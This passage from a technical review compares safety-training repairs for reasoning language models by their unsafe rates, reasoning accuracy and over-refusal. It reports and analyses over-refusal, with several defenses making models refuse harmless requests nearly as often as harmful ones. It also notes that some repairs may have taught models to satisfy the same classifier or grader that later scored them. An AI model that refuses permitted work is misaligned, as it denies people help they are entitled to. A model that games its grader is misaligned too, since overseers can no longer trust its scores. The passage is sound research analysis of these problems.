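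Their argument for this uses KL divergence. Let α be the share of the original model's responses to a prompt that the filter accepts, and let r be any distribution that contains only accepted responses. Then

KL(r ‖ original model) = −log α + KL(r ‖ original model's accepted responses)

The first term comes from dropping unsafe responses and is unavoidable. If the filter accepts half of the model's responses, this term is log 2, or about 0.69. The second term is zero only when r consists of the model's own accepted responses in their original proportions. Using another model's responses would almost always increase it.

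The added instruction also changes the proportions, so ThinkSafe's examples for harmful prompts are not the closest possible ones either. Lee and colleagues accept this because when they filtered Qwen3-8B's responses without the instruction, using SafeChain's five-response rule, the trained model was no safer than the original.

One experiment suggests that the source of the examples matters, although a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee better reasoning. When Lee and colleagues swapped training data between Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, Qwen3's average reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points.

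They also compared several repairs on the same models. In the table, the unsafe rate is averaged across HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest questions the model refused, and reasoning is average accuracy on four tests. All figures are percentages.

| Repair | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, unsafe | Over-refusal | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, unsafe | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
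| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| SAFEPATH | 49.7 | 0.4 | 66.4 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |

ThinkSafe gives the best balance here, but Llama Guard 3 both filtered its training data and measured the unsafe rates, so the method trained models to satisfy the same classifier that later scored them.

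The comparison may also be unfair to SAFEPATH. Lee and colleagues found almost no benefit from it, whereas Jeung and colleagues used it to reduce the same Llama model's unsafe rate on StrongREJECT from 37.3 percent to zero. One likely reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Twenty steps of LoRA training may have changed the model's behavior very little. The over-refusal results fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues' SAFEPATH version of the 7B Qwen distillation refused no harmless XSTest questions, while the version that Fu and colleagues tested refused 41 percent.

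Qwen3-8B's reasoning scores rise after every repair, even DirectRefusal, but probably only because the baseline was measured too low. Much of the gain comes from GPQA, where Lee and colleagues measured 50.7 percent for the model before repair. Jia and colleagues measured 59.5 percent for the same unrepaired model, about what most of the repaired versions scored.

### The dispute over the cost

Jiang and colleagues claim that training on their SafeChain dataset improves safety while preserving mathematics and coding ability. They compared it with training on the same prompts paired with safe GPT-3.5 answers that contained no reasoning. For the 7B Qwen distillation, SafeChain lowered the unsafe rate on StrongREJECT only from 63.6 to 46.6 percent, while the GPT-3.5 answers lowered it to 4.8 percent. But accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 39.3 percent before training, 39.6 percent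 after SafeChain and 14.5 percent after the GPT-3.5 answers.

Some of the other scores in that study are hard to interpret. The 8B Llama distillation went from 5 to 13 correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2024 after training on SafeChain, but safety data probably didn't teach it that much mathematics. Other researchers measured about 50 percent on AIME for the Llama model before any safety training. Jiang and colleagues always chose the most probable next token, the setting that probably trapped VibeThinker-3B in loops.

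*Safety Tax* disputes SafeChain's claim. Its main experiment used s1.1-32B, which was trained from the chat model in the first row below, so the first two rows show a real safety regression. The other rows show the effect of training for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. The harmful score is the percentage of harmful answers to BeaverTails questions, and the other columns show accuracy.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful score |
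| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain examples | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it started from. SafeChain halved the harmful score and lowered average accuracy by 7 points.

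Jiang and colleagues trained on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, including harmless ones. *Safety Tax* used 1,000 SafeChain examples, all of them harmful requests, so its training set included no ordinary problems.

The source of the traces may matter too. On DeepSeek's 32B distillation, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by 1 point but reduced the harmful score only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. On LIMO, another reasoning model made from the Qwen chat model, accuracy fell by 8 points and the harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. *Safety Tax* suggests that accuracy falls less when the examples resemble what the model already writes, which is also the idea behind ThinkSafe.

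Later results mostly support *Safety Tax*'s findings on SafeChain. When Jia and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen distillation on SafeChain, all four reasoning scores fell by between 1 and 4 points and safety didn't improve. Qwen3-8B became less safe, with its AttaQ score falling from 0.73 to 0.49. Lee and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B became less safe, with its unsafe rate on StrongREJECT rising from 4.5 to 39.0 percent. This may be because SafeChain's traces came from a model that refuses less reliably than Qwen3-8B does.

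### Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

If imitation causes much of the accuracy loss, reinforcement learning might avoid it. Jia and colleagues tested this with the STAR-1 prompts by comparing models fine-tuned on STAR-1's responses with models trained by reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty and an existing reward model to score responses. Both safety scores run from 0 to 1, with higher being safer. The other columns show accuracy in percent.

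| Model and training | AttaQ | AirBench | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| With STAR-1 fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| With STAR-1 fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
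| With reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best safety scores for both models, and the only reasoning score it lowered was Qwen3-8B's on GPQA, by 1.2 points. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 also lowered reasoning scores only slightly. The large losses came from fine-tuning on other datasets, such as R2D-R1, which lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 74.2 to 60.1 percent. In this study, the choice of data affected reasoning ability more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

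STAR-1 doesn't work equally well on every model. It raised the R1 distillation's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised the score of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Granite started out safer but ended with a lower score than the distillation, so it had room to improve. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that R1 generated STAR-1's traces.

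Their study also didn't test for over-refusal. AirBench scores rise whenever a model refuses more, so they can't show whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests.

### Repair with 30 prompts

Latif and colleagues followed their audit with a repair of VibeThinker-3B that used only 30 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. Their method, ESPG, uses evolution strategies, which improve a model by trial and error. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model, added small random changes to the weights of each and scored each copy on ten prompts. They then updated the weights:

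new weights = weights + α × (score-weighted sum of the random changes) − α × λ × (weights − original weights)

The last term pulls the model back toward its original weights. With the paper's settings, α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, it undoes 0.5 percent of the accumulated change in each round.

Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses. For harmful requests, the safety of the answer counted for three-quarters of the score and the safety of the trace for one-quarter. For harmless requests, the score depended on the answer's helpfulness. During training, a system prompt told the model to assess each request and refuse harmful ones. Without this instruction, the model might have answered some requests unsafely every time, and training would have had no safe responses to reinforce.

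Latif and colleagues removed the system prompt for the final test, which used 200 harmful requests and eight responses to each. Training lowered the whole-response unsafe rate from 15.4 to 9.9 percent, close to the 10.5 percent they measured for Qwen2.5-3B, which they identify as VibeThinker's starting model. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0 to 92.5 percent, a difference of one problem. The same training without the pull toward the original weights lowered the unsafe rate only to 13.8 percent.

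This result is promising for so little data, but it comes from a single training run on one model. Opus graded the responses in both training and testing, so the model may have learned to produce responses that Opus scores highly. Earlier exploratory runs used the same test requests, so the team could have tuned its choices to them. Latif and colleagues didn't run a separate over-refusal test, though the training rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, which should discourage blanket refusal.

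GRPO left the unsafe rate at 15.2 percent and lowered mathematics accuracy to 88.0 percent. The GRPO run used different training prompts and generated far fewer responses, so these results don't show that evolution strategies are better. GRPO earned the highest reward during training, when the system prompt was present. It may have taught the model to follow that prompt rather than to refuse without it.

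### Better judgment or just more refusals

A repair can lower the unsafe rate by making a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above a cutoff. Scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve centered on 0, and scores for harmful requests follow one centered on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1.

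| Model | Center of harmful scores | Cutoff | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 1 | 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| Lower cutoff | 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Better judgment | 2 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |

Both repairs produce the same unsafe rate, but only the second improves the model's judgment. The distance between the two curves measures that judgment, and it can be estimated from the refusal rates:

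separation = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A separation of 0 means the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often.

Averaging unsafe rates and over-refusal into one score hides the difference between them. Lee and colleagues rank repair methods by the mean of three unsafe rates and one over-refusal rate, where lower is better. A model that refused everything would have unsafe rates of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so it would score 25.0, better than the 29.7 of Qwen3-0.6B after ThinkSafe.

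*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* measured both rates for nine defenses on its four reasoning models. The table shows some results for Qwen3-8B, with the separation calculated from the published rates. RAPO rewards safety analysis proportionate to the request's risk, and STAIR trains a model to prefer better steps of safety reasoning.

| Defense | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
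| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| SAFEPATH opening, inserted without training | 68.2% | 13.5% | 0.63 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 0.63 |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 0.78 |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.02 |

All of these defenses increased over-refusal. After STAIR, the model refused 46.2 percent of harmful requests and 45.3 percent of harmless ones, so its refusals hardly depended on whether a request was harmful. ThinkSafe made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but most of the drop in its unsafe rate came from refusing more often. ThinkSafe reduced that rate from 86.9 to 30.9 percent, and merely lowering the cutoff for refusing would have reduced it to about 38 percent at the same over-refusal rate.

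The researchers conclude that existing defenses mostly make models more likely to refuse, and the results broadly support this. RAPO on OLMo 3 Think is one partial exception. It cut the unsafe rate from 70.6 to 17.7 percent while over-refusal rose from 21.2 to 49.9 percent, which raises the separation from 0.26 to 0.93. The model became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but it is still not very useful if it refuses half of these harmless requests. RAPO made Phi-4-Reasoning refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The separation estimates assume bell curves of equal width, so small differences between them mean little.

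STAR-1 had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Over-refusal fell from 44.9 to 14.8 percent, but the unsafe rate rose from 26.5 to 71.7 percent. OpenAI had already taught this model to reason about its own policy, and training on R1's traces may have disrupted that.

Starting OLMo's reasoning trace with SAFEPATH's safety text reduced the number of stance changes that affected its final answer from 0.19 to 0.03 per trace. The opening seems to settle the outcome early instead of prompting the model to weigh the request.

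The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on which harmless prompts are used. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused 1.2 percent of harmless XSTest questions after ThinkSafe, compared with 44.6 percent on the harder collection here. Differences in how the two teams trained the model may explain part of the gap. But even before either team trained it, the model refused 6.0 percent of the harder prompts and 0.4 percent of the XSTest questions, so a low refusal rate on XSTest is weak evidence that a repair hasn't made a model too cautious.

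A more direct remedy is to penalize over-refusal during training. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 for a safe response to a harmful request, but rewarded a response to a harmless request only if it was safe and didn't refuse. Half of their 3,000 training prompts were harmful and half were harmless, so a model that refused everything would get only half the possible reward. They also saved traces that had started to become unsafe and had the model continue from that point, to train it to recover from its own mistakes. They report better resistance to jailbreaks without more over-refusal, but measured over-refusal on XSTest.
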